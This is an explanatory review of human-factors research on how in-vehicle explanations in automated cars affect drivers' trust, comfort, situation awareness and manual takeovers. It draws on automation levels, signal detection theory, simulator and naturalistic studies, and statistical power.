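# In-vehicle explanations and manual takeovers in simulated self-driving cars

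## What are takeovers and in-vehicle explanations?

A takeover is the moment a person resumes control of a car that was driving itself. An in-vehicle explanation is speech, text or graphics telling the people inside such a car what it perceives, what it will do, or why. For about a decade, human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have looked for a link between explanations and takeovers. They mostly use simulated cars, in which a bad decision can't injure anyone.

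*Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (Avetisyan, Ayoub and Zhou, 2022) describes a study of unexpected manoeuvres. In one test scene, a car driving itself through a simulated city stops abruptly next to a bus, for no visible reason. It waits for a few seconds, and the person inside has to decide whether it has detected something or malfunctioned. Then a pedestrian crosses from behind the bus, and the car drives on. Participants only watched the scene on video, whereas someone with pedals could have pressed the accelerator.

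### What each level of automation asks of the person

Whether the person in that car should do anything depends on how much of the driving the car does. The usual scale runs from 0 to 5 and comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). That wording is still current, because its technical equivalent, ISO's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), remains in its first edition. At level 0 the person does all the driving, and at level 1 the car handles either steering or speed.

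A level 2 car steers and sets its own speed, but the person is still the driver and must supervise it. This means watching both the road and the system, and correcting the system's mistakes without waiting for an alert. SAE International gives the example of a driver who brakes after noticing that adaptive cruise control is failing to keep its distance from the car in front on a bend. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which sets the United Nations rules for approving level 2 systems, makes the driver responsible throughout. It requires the car to supply enough information for supervision, check the driver's hands or gaze, and come to a stop if the driver ignores its warnings. UNECE delegates endorsed looser rules in January 2026, according to ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules opens door* (2026), a statement from a road safety group that opposes the change. The new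 rules let drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways while the system checks that they are looking ahead.

At level 3 the car does all the driving within set conditions, and the person becomes a fallback driver ("fallback-ready user" in the standard). This person may stop watching the road but has to respond when the car asks for help or when something has obviously broken, such as a burst tyre. SAE International distinguishes this readiness from monitoring by comparing it to noticing a fire alarm, which people can do without monitoring the alarm.

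At levels 4 and 5, the person is a passenger, and if something goes wrong, the car brings itself to a safe stop without help. A level 4 car can do this only within a set domain, such as motorways in fair weather, while a level 5 car can do it wherever a typical human driver could cope. A level 4 car may prompt its passenger to drive when the motorway ends, but it is designed to stop safely if the passenger sleeps through the prompt, so the standard does not count the prompt as a request to intervene. Cars at these levels may also delay handing over control to a passenger who wants to drive.

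The levels describe the duties that designers intended users to have, which users don't always carry out. A level 3 user who falls asleep is still the fallback driver, but is failing in that duty. Levels also apply to whichever feature is switched on, so the same car can be level 2 in town and level 3 in a motorway jam.

Prototypes add one more role, the professional safety driver. The formal name in SAE International's *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing* (2020) is "in-vehicle fallback test driver". AVSC's industry guide, *Best Practice for in-vehicle fallback test driver (safety operator) selection* (2019), makes this person responsible for safe oversight of level 4 and 5 tests on public roads, and provides for special training and periodic re-evaluation. SAE International classes a prototype by what its makers intend it to become, so a car can count as level 4 while the person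 inside does something very close to a level 2 supervisor's job. The job is hard to do well. Avetisyan and colleagues cite the fatal crash of an Uber test car in Arizona in 2018, in which the safety driver was on her phone and did not notice a pedestrian crossing the road.

### Requested and unprompted, needed and unneeded

Either the car or the driver can start a takeover. When the car does, it gives a takeover request, such as a chime and a dashboard message, and the driver resumes control. Level 3 automation depends on drivers responding to these requests.

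An unprompted intervention is a takeover, brake press or override that the person starts without being asked. It doesn't have to end the automated driving. UNECE defines a driver override as any temporary intervention through the brakes, transmission, accelerator or steering, so briefly pressing the brake counts even if the car keeps steering itself. Supervising a level 2 system includes making unprompted interventions, while a level 4 passenger has no duty to make any, though some people will want to.

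An intervention is needed if the car would have failed without it, and unneeded otherwise. Suppose the person in the car beside the bus overrides its stop and accelerates. The car was already handling the situation correctly, so the intervention is unneeded, and it may also kill someone. If the car had instead missed the pedestrian and kept going, and the person had braked, the intervention would have been needed. In a simulator, the experimenter usually knows what the car would have done if left alone, because its behaviour was scripted in advance. On a real road, somebody has to reconstruct this afterwards. The person in the seat has to act without knowing, which is one reason why a count of interventions is ambiguous on its own.

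Takeover requests are also limited because the car can issue them only for problems it has detected. In a silent failure, the car misses a hazard or plans an unsafe path and gives no warning, so the person's only option is to intervene unprompted.

### Kinds of explanation

Explanations differ first in content. The stop beside the bus could come with any of these messages:

| Content | Example |
| --- | --- |
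| What the car is doing | "Braking." |
| Why | "Braking because someone may step into the road." |
| What it perceives | "Running pedestrian detected." |
| What it plans | "Waiting here, then continuing straight on." |
| How sure it is | "Pedestrian behind bus: 70 percent certain." |

Avetisyan and colleagues used the third message; the others are illustrations. Real systems can combine these messages, and the experiments often do. A percentage can also express risk rather than confidence. The same team's fullest explanation included a "90% risk of hitting a pedestrian", which predicts what may happen on the street but doesn't indicate how much to trust the car's sensors.

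Researchers label explanations inconsistently, so it is safer to compare the messages themselves than their names. In the earlier experiments that Avetisyan and colleagues review, a "how" message describes the action ("the car is braking") and a "why" message gives the reason ("obstacle ahead"). In their own framework, "what" refers to the input from the environment and "how" refers to the way the car interprets it. Kaufman (2025), in *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems*, uses "what" and "why", and one of the "what" explanations is an image of the ideal racing line, projected for a learner on a simulated track.

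The timing of an explanation also limits what it can change. "Pedestrian ahead, stopping" can affect whether the person intervenes this time because it arrives before the car brakes. If the car explains afterwards that it stopped for a pedestrian, the message can only affect what the person does next time. Avetisyan and colleagues showed their messages before the car acted. They also describe an experiment in which drivers learned the reason for a takeover request only after taking over.

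Explanations can reach the driver through different channels. A voice can say "stopping for a pedestrian" to someone who is looking at a phone, but the sentence takes a second or two, which is a long time in an emergency. Text on a dashboard screen, such as "Pedestrian detected", can be reread but draws the eyes down. A head-up display projects graphics onto the windscreen, so it can put a bright outline around the pedestrian while the driver keeps looking at the road. Sound without words is another option. Kim (2024), in *Designing Human-Machine Interaction for Trustworthy Automated Vehicles*, tested spatial sound for announcing manoeuvres. A simple example would be a tone from the left before the car moves left.

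### How researchers stage the situation

The cheapest method is an online video. Avetisyan and colleagues recruited 340 licensed drivers in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and assigned them to seven groups. Six groups got explanations with one of three amounts of content, either as text alone or as text with a synthesized voice. The seventh got none. Everyone watched six simulated drives of 30 to 45 seconds and rated the car after each. This kind of study can reach many people and show them all the same events, but it cannot record takeovers because participants have no car to control. The team also notes that the setting was not very realistic and that participants had no competing activity. They may have watched the screen more closely than they would watch the road on the way to work.

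Simulators give the participant controls. A desktop simulator typically has one to three monitors with a gaming wheel and pedals. A full-cab simulator puts the participant in a real car body surrounded by projected scenery, and some also move, so that braking pushes the body forward. Kaufman used a full-motion simulator for the racing experiment. Virtual reality recreates part of this experience with a headset. The participant can turn to look for whatever is hidden behind the bus, but the headset blocks the view of the real cabin and can cause nausea. All of these simulators record when and how hard the participant brakes. None carries a risk of injury, so participants may be more willing to wait and see what happens than they would be on a motorway.

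In a Wizard-of-Oz study, a hidden human, the "wizard", plays the part of the automation, so researchers can run the study without a suitable automated car. In a laboratory, the wizard may sit in the next room and steer the simulated car or trigger its spoken messages. On a public road, the wizard may drive from behind a partition while the participant believes that a computer is in charge. The motion and traffic are then real, but the trials are harder to compare because no human drives a route exactly the same way twice. Researchers can also combine methods, as Kim did with simulator experiments, an online survey and an on-road study in a car with several levels of automation.

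### Trust, situation awareness and mental models

Between the explanation and the brake pedal sits the person's state of mind, and three terms for it recur throughout this research.

*Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems*, a review by Tekkesinoglu, Habibovic and Kunze (2025), adopts a definition of trust as the attitude that an agent, here the car, will help someone reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and leaves them vulnerable. Trust depends partly on the person's temperament and what they have read or heard, and partly on the current traffic and weather. Researchers mostly measure it by questionnaire. Avetisyan and colleagues, for example, asked people to rate their agreement with six statements, such as "I would have performed better than the AV in this situation", on a seven-point scale. People may not act according to their trust, since someone who trusts the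 car may still brake out of habit and someone who distrusts it may freeze.

Trust calibration is the match between how much a person trusts the car and how well it performs. According to Kim, too much trust can lead to misuse and sometimes fatal accidents, while too little leads people to abandon a system that would have helped them.

Situation awareness means perceiving what is around the car, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. The three steps come from the psychologist Mica Endsley. In the bus scene, they would be noticing the pedestrian, realising that the pedestrian means to cross, and foreseeing a collision if the car does not wait. The standard test pauses the scenario and asks people questions about it. Avetisyan and colleagues paused each video halfway and asked three multiple-choice questions, one per step, for a maximum of 18 points over the six drives. Someone who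 has stopped watching the road is "out of the loop" and has to regain situation awareness before they can take over well. A level 3 car allows this inattention but occasionally requires the driver to take over.

A mental model is a person's working idea of how the car behaves and why, for instance that it brakes early for pedestrians or copes badly with faded lane markings. It lasts from one trip to the next, whereas situation awareness concerns the street at that moment. A mental model can also be wrong, and the driver may not notice until the error matters. Kim asked drivers in an online survey questions like whether the car still steers after the driver presses the brake, and found no dominant answer.

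### What an explanation is for

Explanations can be designed to comfort passengers or to help people supervise the car, and designers do not always say which they intend. A passenger who hears "stopping for a pedestrian" knows that the stop is not a fault and can go back to a book. Tekkesinoglu and colleagues have comfort in mind when they write that fully automated cars must communicate well to relieve the discomfort of having no control. Explanations meant for supervision help a person judge whether the car is driving properly and step in if it is not. UNECE requires level 2 cars to give drivers enough information to do this. The same words can serve either purpose. On hearing "pedestrian detected" beside the bus, one person will sit back while another will lean forward to check that there is a pedestrian.

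## What does a change in the number of interventions show?

Explanations may reduce interventions both among drivers who check them and among drivers who simply relax. On hearing "pedestrian detected", one driver may look and see that the car is right, while another sits back without checking and may stay relaxed when the car is wrong. Researchers who count only interventions will record the same improvement for both.

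### Better judgement or greater reluctance

Signal detection theory offers a way to tell these two drivers apart. It covers tasks in which people sort two kinds of event on imperfect evidence, such as X-rays of diseased and healthy patients. For someone in an automated car, the two kinds are situations in which the car would fail without help and situations in which it would cope. The person either intervenes or doesn't, which gives four outcomes:

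| | Driver intervenes | Driver does not intervene |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Car would fail | Hit (needed intervention) | Miss |
| Car would cope | False alarm (unneeded intervention) | Correct rejection |

Signal detection theory assumes that the driver continually judges how bad the situation looks and intervenes once it looks worse than some threshold, called the criterion. Failures look worse than non-failures on average, but the two overlap. A car that has missed a pedestrian can drive smoothly until the last second, and a car that has detected one can stop for no visible reason. The number of interventions therefore depends both on the driver's sensitivity, meaning how well they tell failures from non-failures, and on their criterion, meaning how much evidence they want before acting. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) describes the separation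 of these two as the theory's main contribution to psychology.

The calculation needs only two rates. The hit rate is the share of failures in which the driver intervenes, and the false-alarm rate is the share of non-failures in which the driver intervenes. Sensitivity (d′) and the criterion (c) are then:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is 0.84 and z(0.2) is −0.84. A driver with a d′ of 0 cannot tell failures from non-failures, and higher values mean better judgement. A positive c means the driver tends to hold back, and a negative c means the driver is quick to step in.

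In an invented example, drivers meet 1,000 situations, and the car would fail in 50 of them. Without explanations, drivers intervene 230 times, in 40 of the 50 failures and 190 of the other 950 situations. Their hit rate is 80 percent and their false-alarm rate 20 percent, so d′ is 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68 and c is 0. The carmaker then adds explanations, and interventions fall to 140. The table shows two ways this could happen.

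| | Hits | Misses | False alarms | All interventions | d′ | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No explanations | 40 | 10 | 190 | 230 | 1.68 | 0 |
| Explanations sharpen judgement | 45 | 5 | 95 | 140 | 2.56 | 0 |
| Explanations only reassure | about 34 | about 16 | about 106 | 140 | 1.68 | about 0.38 |

The number of interventions is 140 whether the explanations sharpen drivers' judgement or only reassure them. With sharper judgement, missed failures fall from 10 to 5. Drivers who are only reassured spot trouble no better than before but want more evidence before they act, so missed failures rise from 10 to 16.

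Some obvious alternatives to the raw count also fail to distinguish sharper judgement from mere reassurance. The share of correct decisions rises from 80 percent to 90 percent with sharper judgement. It also rises to 88 percent with reassurance, because failures are rare and leaving the car alone is usually right. The share of interventions that were needed rises from 17 percent to 32 percent with sharper judgement and to 24 percent with reassurance. To tell the two apart, an experimenter has to look at the misses separately.

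In the example, reassurance spares drivers 84 unneeded interventions but leads them to miss 6 more failures, so it does more good than harm if a miss is less than 14 times as bad as an unneeded intervention. That might be true when the failure is a clumsy lane change, but surely not when it is a collision with a pedestrian. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) gives the general rule that the best criterion depends on how common failures are and how good or bad each outcome is. Suppose that a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm. By the standard formula, drivers with the original d′ of 1.68 should then intervene about 580 times in the 1,000 situations, more than twice as often as they did at first, and would catch 48 of the 50 failures. The same drivers should intervene less often in a car that fails much less often, or where an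 unneeded intervention is itself dangerous, as it was beside the bus.

Factory inspection is a close parallel to supervising a car. Stanislaw and Todorov note that quality-control inspectors often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, usually because their criterion for calling an item faulty has moved, not because they have become worse at seeing faults. Remedies that work for a changed criterion would fail for a reduced ability to see faults. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the same distinction to people who check AI systems for inaccurate and unfair outputs.

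Driving experiments do not always produce the data for this calculation. If the simulated car never fails, there are no hits or misses, and a fall in interventions can only be a fall in false alarms. Silent-failure experiments do supply hits and misses, but experimenters can stage only a few failures per person before participants start expecting them. Someone who meets a single failure has a hit rate of 0 or 100 percent, for which z is infinite. Researchers can pool participants' data or apply a small correction, as *Pre-stimulus beta power mediates explicit and implicit perceptual biases* did for people who gave no false alarms. Continuous driving also isn't divided into 1,000 situations, so researchers have to decide what counts as an opportunity for a false alarm. And d′ measures sensitivity alone only if the driver's sense of trouble follows bell curves of equal width for failures and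 non-failures. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, researchers cannot test this assumption with yes-or-no decisions alone.

### Weighting decisions by what they are worth

A missed turning and a missed pedestrian affect d′ and c equally. In *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*, Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025) propose a measure of decision quality that instead weights each decision by how much people care about its outcome. They have in mind a car that gives advice, such as "avoid" or "do not avoid" at a junction, and leaves the decision to the driver.

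To set the weights, the team gave an online questionnaire to 315 people in China. It covered choosing a route, overtaking, and avoiding another vehicle. Participants rated every combination of advice and decision from −10 to 10, assuming the advice was correct. When the car advised avoiding a vehicle, doing so scored 5.57 on average and not doing so scored −3.96. When the car advised that there was no need to avoid anything, carrying on scored 2.77 and avoiding anyway scored 0.25.

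The measure combines these ratings with the accuracy of the car's advice:

Actual achieved gain = Σ [p × G(advice right) + (1 − p) × G(advice wrong)]

Here p is the probability that the advice is right, G is the rating of the driver's decision in each case, and the sum runs over all the driver's decisions. The optimal perceived gain is the highest value this sum could have reached if the driver had decided differently. The difference between the two measures how far the driver fell short of that optimum.

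The average ratings can be used to calculate when a driver should ignore the car's advice. Suppose the advice is 90 percent accurate and the car advises against avoiding. Carrying on then has an expected rating of 0.9 × 2.77 + 0.1 × (−3.96) = 2.10, while avoiding has one of 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 5.57 = 0.78, so the driver should carry on. At 60 percent accuracy the expected ratings are 0.08 and 2.38, so the driver should make the avoidance manoeuvre regardless of the car's advice. The two options are equal at an accuracy of about 79 percent. Below that, a driver who keeps making unneeded avoidance manoeuvres is deciding sensibly.

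Two experiments then compared real decisions with this optimum. In each, 54 people watched a simulated drive on a monitor, heard how accurate the system was and what it advised, and pressed one of two keys. The first experiment varied the accuracy (60, 90 or 99 percent) and set no time limit. Participants gained on average 15.4 percent less than the optimum, and they took 3.5 seconds to decide. In the second experiment, the stated accuracy was always 90 percent and time was limited. Participants gained 48.8 percent less than the optimum when they had 0.5 seconds, 38.4 percent less with 1.5 seconds and 24.4 percent less with 2.5 seconds. Under time pressure, they followed the advice more often when the task was to avoid a collision, and chose the cautious option more often in the other two tasks.

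Zhang and colleagues summarise this as near-optimal decisions when people have more than 3.5 seconds. But 3.5 seconds is the average time people took when they weren't rushed, and the team never tested it as a limit. Decisions got steadily worse as the time limit shrank from 2.5 seconds to half a second. This matters for spoken explanations because the team started timing only after the voice had finished, whereas on a road the hazard keeps approaching while the explanation is still playing.

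The measure is practical because it doesn't require knowing whether the car would really have failed, and it correlated fairly well with the share of objectively correct decisions (0.77 and 0.85 in the two experiments). But it rests on perceived value, so people who underrate a danger can score well while making bad choices. The participants never touched a steering wheel or saw the result of a decision. The measure would also be hard to apply to a silent failure, in which the car offers no advice for the driver to accept or reject.

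### Why drivers intervene on real roads

Many drivers on real roads intervene for reasons other than a possible mistake by the car, but all of these measures rest on the assumption that they are responding to one. For *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving*, Schwager, Grimm and colleagues (2024) lent test cars to Porsche employees for a week of commuting in south-western Germany and got usable data from 17 of them. The cars had a level 1 system that set the speed from map data, traffic signs and the vehicle ahead, while the drivers steered. After each intervention, which could be a pedal press or a change to the set speed, drivers recorded a voice note on what they had done and why.

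The drivers intervened 3,335 times over 4,334 km, or once every 1.7 minutes. With each driver weighted equally, 53.7 percent of the interventions came from personal preference. Traffic situations that the system was not built to handle accounted for 27.7 percent, and wrong data from maps, sign recognition or sensors for 12.3 percent. The rest were accidental, unexplained or miscellaneous.

The largest category of intervention was changing speed on a straight road, and in about 85 percent of those cases the driver was exceeding the legal limit. An explanation such as "driving at 50 because the limit is 50" would give such a driver no new information. Most of the traffic interventions were for braking at red lights or at junctions where the driver had to give way. These were necessary, and a display that made drivers less inclined to brake at red lights would be dangerous. Cases in which the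 car had failed to detect a vehicle ahead, the closest here to a silent failure, made up only about 3 percent of all interventions.

Drivers who intervened more often per minute were also less satisfied with the system (a rank correlation of −0.60), which gives carmakers a reason besides safety to want fewer interventions. Schwager and colleagues found a significant correlation for interventions in situations that the system was meant to handle, but not for other interventions. They suggest that drivers may forgive a system for limits they know about. However, a sample of 17 people is too small to establish that the two correlations differ.

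The follow-up experiment shows that interventions can fall even when the car gives drivers no explanations. Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, had 43 regular users of driver assistance drive the same simulated route repeatedly while the system learned from their corrections. Because drivers react late, the algorithm applied each pedal correction up to three seconds of driving earlier on the route. It then averaged the driver's speed with its own, since drivers also overreact. Drivers intervened significantly less often with the adaptive system than with the ordinary one and were more satisfied. The system was designed to handle every situation on the route, so every intervention was voluntary and the experiment could not test whether drivers would miss a failure.

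A much larger set of recordings suggests that drivers of level 2 cars also often take over for routine reasons. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers in 99 car models, with video and vehicle data from ten seconds before to ten seconds after each one. In about 60 percent of the takeovers, the driver was turning, changing lanes, or stopping for a traffic light or sign. That share is approximate because a second round of labelling on 325 clips agreed with the first only 79 percent of the time. The drivers did not tell the researchers why they took over, so some of the remaining takeovers may also reflect personal preference.

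Wang and Zhou also reviewed 749 cases with signs of danger, such as hard braking or a very short time to collision. In 43 percent, the car was closing rapidly on a vehicle ahead, and in 11 percent, another vehicle had cut in. In 13 percent, the car's logged data omitted a vehicle plainly visible on the video, included it late, or did not match the video. A silent failure could look like this, but the recordings don't identify which component, if any, was at fault. The 749 cases also don't measure how common danger is, because several selection rules picked the most extreme 2 percent of events.

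Even a needed intervention may come too late. In 78.5 percent of 2,031 takeovers in which the car was still gaining on the vehicle ahead, the time to collision fell lower in the five seconds after the takeover than in the five seconds before. Counting only whether drivers intervened when needed would treat a driver who brakes in good time and one who brakes just before impact as equally successful.

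Wang and Zhou acknowledge that their recordings cannot show what would have happened if the assistance had stayed on. Without knowing that, nobody can confidently sort real takeovers into hits and false alarms. This is the best argument for using simulators.

### What simulators leave out

*Your Interface, Your Control* (2025), an experiment on takeover requests, acknowledges that a simulated crash has no real consequences for the driver, but notes that participants reacted fast enough to suggest they took the task seriously. This is somewhat reassuring for studies of requested takeovers, in which people have been told to act. It is less reassuring for studies of unprompted interventions, in which people have to decide whether acting is worth the risk. Without real danger, participants may be more willing to wait, but they may also be more willing to take the wheel. The same doubt applies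 to experiments that use a virtual-reality headset, such as the Delft experiment on unprompted interventions described below.

Participants usually spend only a short time with the automated system. For *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025), researchers at Delft University of Technology put each participant through nine takeovers, and each request came 30 to 60 seconds after the session began. Drivers would not accept such frequent requests in a car they owned. Participants also learn to expect the next request. In *Your Interface, Your Control*, some could predict roughly when it would come even after the researchers lengthened the automated stretches.

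Short sessions are a particular problem for research on explanations because trust and mental models take time to form. In pre-tests for their commuting study, Schwager and colleagues found that drivers new to the system used it cautiously and only began correcting behaviour they disliked once they had got to know it. An hour-long experiment may therefore record few interventions made out of preference. It may also end before people grow complacent, if explanations do make them complacent.

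Participants in takeover studies are often young. In *Text a Bit Longer or Drive Now?* (2024), which studied how drivers return to driving after texting, they were mostly college students, and they drove on a straight road without traffic. It is not obvious how to correct for age, because findings on its effect differ. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a systematic review of 100 articles by Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), includes an experiment in which older drivers took an average of 4.33 seconds to take over after reading, compared with 3.61 seconds for younger drivers. Another experiment in the review found no significant difference between age groups.

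The same review contains a warning about applying simulator results to real cars. Liang and colleagues calculated a mean takeover time of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers. A meta-analysis of 520 cases from the research literature had found a mean of 2.72 seconds, and the averages of individual cases ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Most drivers' times are near the lower end, but some drivers need far longer, so either mean is a poor guide to how long the slowest drivers take.

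*Your Interface, Your Control* predicts a gap in the opposite direction, with real drivers slower than its participants, because real drivers would go for long periods without having to do anything. Both gaps could exist. The manufacturers' figures plausibly come from trained people who were watching the road, whereas experimenters often distract participants with a video or a phone call. Commuters in a level 3 car would have neither the training nor the attention of a test driver, so their takeover times may be very different from 1.14 seconds.

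Even if a simulator makes everyone react half a second too fast, the difference between groups with and without explanations may still be accurate, as long as the artificial setting affects both groups equally. It may not do so here, because a calm voice probably reassures people less when they have nothing to fear. The comparison is most trustworthy for questions about understanding, such as whether a participant knew why the car had stopped, and least trustworthy for questions about fear.

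### How many participants are enough

A study with too few drivers gives unreliable results, even if the simulator is perfect. Researchers usually measure an effect's size with Cohen's d (unrelated to d′), the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation within the groups. Power is the probability that an experiment will detect an effect that exists. Researchers conventionally aim for 80 percent power, with a 5 percent risk of a false positive.

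With 18 people in each of two groups, an experiment has 80 percent power only if the true difference is at least about d = 0.96. For example, if drivers without explanations intervened six times on average, with a standard deviation of three, explanations would have to prevent nearly three of those six interventions. An effect about half that size (d = 0.5) would still be worth knowing about, but an experiment with 18 people per group would miss it about seven times in ten. Reaching 80 percent power for that effect takes 64 people per group.

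Small experiments also exaggerate the effects they find. With 18 people per group, an observed difference has to reach about d = 0.68 to be statistically significant. If the true effect is 0.5, every significant result in the expected direction will overstate it. A reader who sees only the significant results will overestimate the effect of explanations.

Differences between drivers make this worse, because they increase the standard deviation. In the German commuting data, six of the 17 drivers accounted for over 80 percent of the times a driver delayed braking for a lower speed limit, and two drivers never set the speed above the limit. Experimenters can remove much of this variation by having every participant drive both with and without explanations, as Zhang and colleagues did with different time limits. The drawback is that participants remember the explanations. Someone who learned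 on the first drive that the car stops for hidden pedestrians will still know it on the second, when the voice is off.

Missed failures are the hardest outcome to study. In the invented example above, reassurance lowered the hit rate from 80 to 68 percent, and sharper judgement raised it to 90 percent. If each participant meets one failure, an experiment would need roughly 200 people per group to detect either change with 80 percent power. The simulator experiments by Schwager's and Zhang's teams had 43 and 54 participants in total, respectively. A small experiment that finds fewer interventions and "no significant difference" in missed failures is therefore weak evidence that explanations are safe.

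## Do explanations make people more comfortable in a self-driving car?

Explanations can make people trust a self-driving car slightly more and see it as slightly less risky, at least when they are correct and arrive before the car acts. It is less clear whether they make people more comfortable, because most experiments have measured trust, anxiety or perceived safety instead. In one experiment, researchers asked 232 people directly about comfort, but everyone received explanations, so we can't tell how they would have felt without any.

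Comfort means feeling at ease about letting the car drive, and anxiety is fear or worry. Perceived safety is a belief about how likely the ride is to end in harm, and some questionnaires measure its opposite, perceived risk. All of these differ from trust. Someone with a fear of flying may trust the pilot and believe the accident statistics but still feel anxious until the plane lands. In *Look Who's Talking Now*, Du, Haspiel and colleagues (2019) found a correlation of only −0.32 between trust in a simulated car and anxiety about it, so trust accounted for about a tenth of the variation in anxiety. Trust correlated much more strongly with liking for the car (0.78).

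Researchers sometimes blur terms such as comfort, trust and anxiety. *What Did My Car Say?* (Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues, 2025) uses its question about comfort as a proxy for trust. *The Impact of Explanation Design on User Perception in Autonomous Driving Scenarios* (Jin, Fang and colleagues, 2025) cites Du's experiment as evidence that advance explanations reduce anxiety, but the experiment found no effect on anxiety.

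### Describing the action or giving the reason

An early experiment at Stanford found that drivers did not drive best with the messages they liked best. For *Why did my car just do that?* (2014), Koo, Kwac and colleagues had 64 students drive a 12 km course in a simulator built from half a Ford Mustang. The students did the ordinary driving, but the car braked by itself when a collision was imminent, for example when a pedestrian stepped into the road. Three of the four groups heard a voice message about a second before the car braked. One group heard what the car was doing ("Car is braking"), another heard why ("Obstacle ahead"), and a third heard both ("Car is braking due to obstacle ahead"). The fourth group heard no message.

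Afterwards, the students rated how intelligent, helpful, dominant and reliable the car seemed. Those who had heard a reason gave it a higher total score than those who had not (24.32 against 21.35, or nearly 0.6 standard deviations). They also rated how anxious, annoyed and frustrated they had felt. Students who heard only the reason reported the least negative feeling, and those who heard both the action and the reason reported the most. Koo and colleagues suggest that the longer message was too much to take in while driving.

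Students who heard the longer message nevertheless drove best. Those who heard both parts ran over the edge of the road 1.06 times on average, compared with 2.81 times for those who heard only "Car is braking", a large difference of about 1.3 standard deviations. The team thinks "Car is braking" gives drivers the impression that the car is in charge, so they become passive and neglect the steering as well. They recommend giving both parts when safety is at stake and the reason alone at other times.

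This evidence is weaker than its influence suggests. Only one of six driving measures, road-edge excursions, showed an effect, and six tests at the usual 5 percent threshold have about a one in four chance of producing at least one false positive. The results on feelings also contain errors. The paper reports p < 0.001 for a test statistic that corresponds to a p-value of about 0.02. It also states that higher scores mean better feelings, but gives the higher score (15.57 against 11.75) to the group it describes as feeling worse. The scores make sense as sums of the three negative ratings, since an average on a ten-point scale can't exceed 10. On that reading, the two groups differ by about 0.64 standard deviations, which could still be chance with 16 people in each.

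A second experiment by Koo's team, in 2016, gave a clearer result on anxiety. According to Du and colleagues, drivers who heard why the car was about to act were less anxious and more alert, and felt more in control, than drivers who heard nothing.

### Before the action or after it

Du and colleagues then compared different timings for explanations in a car that needed no help from the person inside. Thirty-two people sat in a stationary Nissan Versa surrounded by projected scenery and took four drives of six to eight minutes at level 4. On each drive, the car took three unexpected but reasonable actions, such as changing its route or stopping for a police vehicle. One drive had no explanations. On another, a voice explained each action seven seconds in advance ("Oversized vehicle blocking roadway. Slowing down."). On a third, the explanation came within a second after the action ("Roadway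 obstruction, changed lanes."). On the remaining drive, the car asked for permission ("Vehicle with hazard lights ahead, slow down?") and did not act if the person refused.

Participants rated their trust significantly higher when the car gave an explanation in advance than on any of the other drives. They also preferred the car that explained in advance to the one that gave no explanation. The paper reports no effect sizes, but its test statistics imply that the type of drive accounted for 13 percent of the variation in trust and 11 percent of the variation in preference, after setting aside stable differences between people (partial eta squared of 0.13 and 0.11). Explanations given afterwards helped so little that, when the two timings were averaged, giving explanations had no significant advantage over giving none.

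Explanations had little effect on anxiety (p = 0.67, partial eta squared 0.02) and no significant effect on mental workload (p = 0.09). One likely reason is that people were not very anxious to begin with, averaging 2.59 on a scale from 1 to 7. Du and colleagues point out that the drivers in Koo's 2016 study were partly in control and could feel the car departing from what they were doing, whereas the passengers of a level 4 car had no driving to do. Explanations may therefore calm people mainly in cars that make them nervous.

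Being able to refuse the car's actions did not produce the extra trust the team had predicted. When participants ranked the four drives by trust, they placed the car that asked for permission about level with the car that explained in advance. But on the questionnaire, they trusted it less and considered it less intelligent. The researchers suggest that a car that asks may seem unable to decide for itself, and that making repeated decisions is tiring. Passengers may still want a way to stop an action they dislike, but they may not want the car to ask them about every slowdown.

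Some of the difference in trust may come from the events rather than the timing of the explanations, because each type of drive had its own list of events. The advance explanations covered an oversized vehicle, heavy traffic and an approaching police car, while the late ones covered a police car on the hard shoulder, a truck that had stopped abruptly and a road hazard. Nobody took over on any of the drives, because participants had been told they did not need to, so the experiment can't show whether higher trust would have led to fewer interventions.

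### How much to explain

More information doesn't reliably increase trust. Avetisyan and colleagues used explanations of three lengths in their online study of unexpected manoeuvres, based on the three steps of situation awareness. When the car stopped beside the bus, the shortest explanation mentioned only the running pedestrian, the middle one added that the pedestrian intended to cross, and the longest also gave the risk of a collision.

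All three versions improved situation awareness, and explanation content accounted for about a quarter of the variation in scores. Some of that gain may come from reading the captions rather than understanding the situation, because the test included questions such as which road user was in front of the car, and a caption about a pedestrian can reveal the answer. Only the middle version raised trust above the level of the group without explanations, and the effect was much smaller, at about 3 percent of the variation. That version also required the most mental effort.

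The researchers think the information about collision risk was redundant, because people could already foresee the danger once they knew the pedestrian meant to cross. It may also have alarmed them. One of the six statements in the trust questionnaire was "The situation was risky", so a message that makes people more aware of danger can lower the trust score even if their opinion of the car's driving stays the same. The study did not measure comfort separately.

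Kim, Yeo and colleagues (2023), in *What and When to Explain?*, tested explanations on real roads. Passengers rode in a car with mixed reality, which adds computer graphics to a view of the real surroundings. The graphics showed what the car perceived, what it was paying attention to, or both, and appeared either all the time or only when traffic was risky. Showing what the car perceived improved trust, perceived safety and situation awareness without adding mental effort, even though the display gave no reasons for the car's actions.

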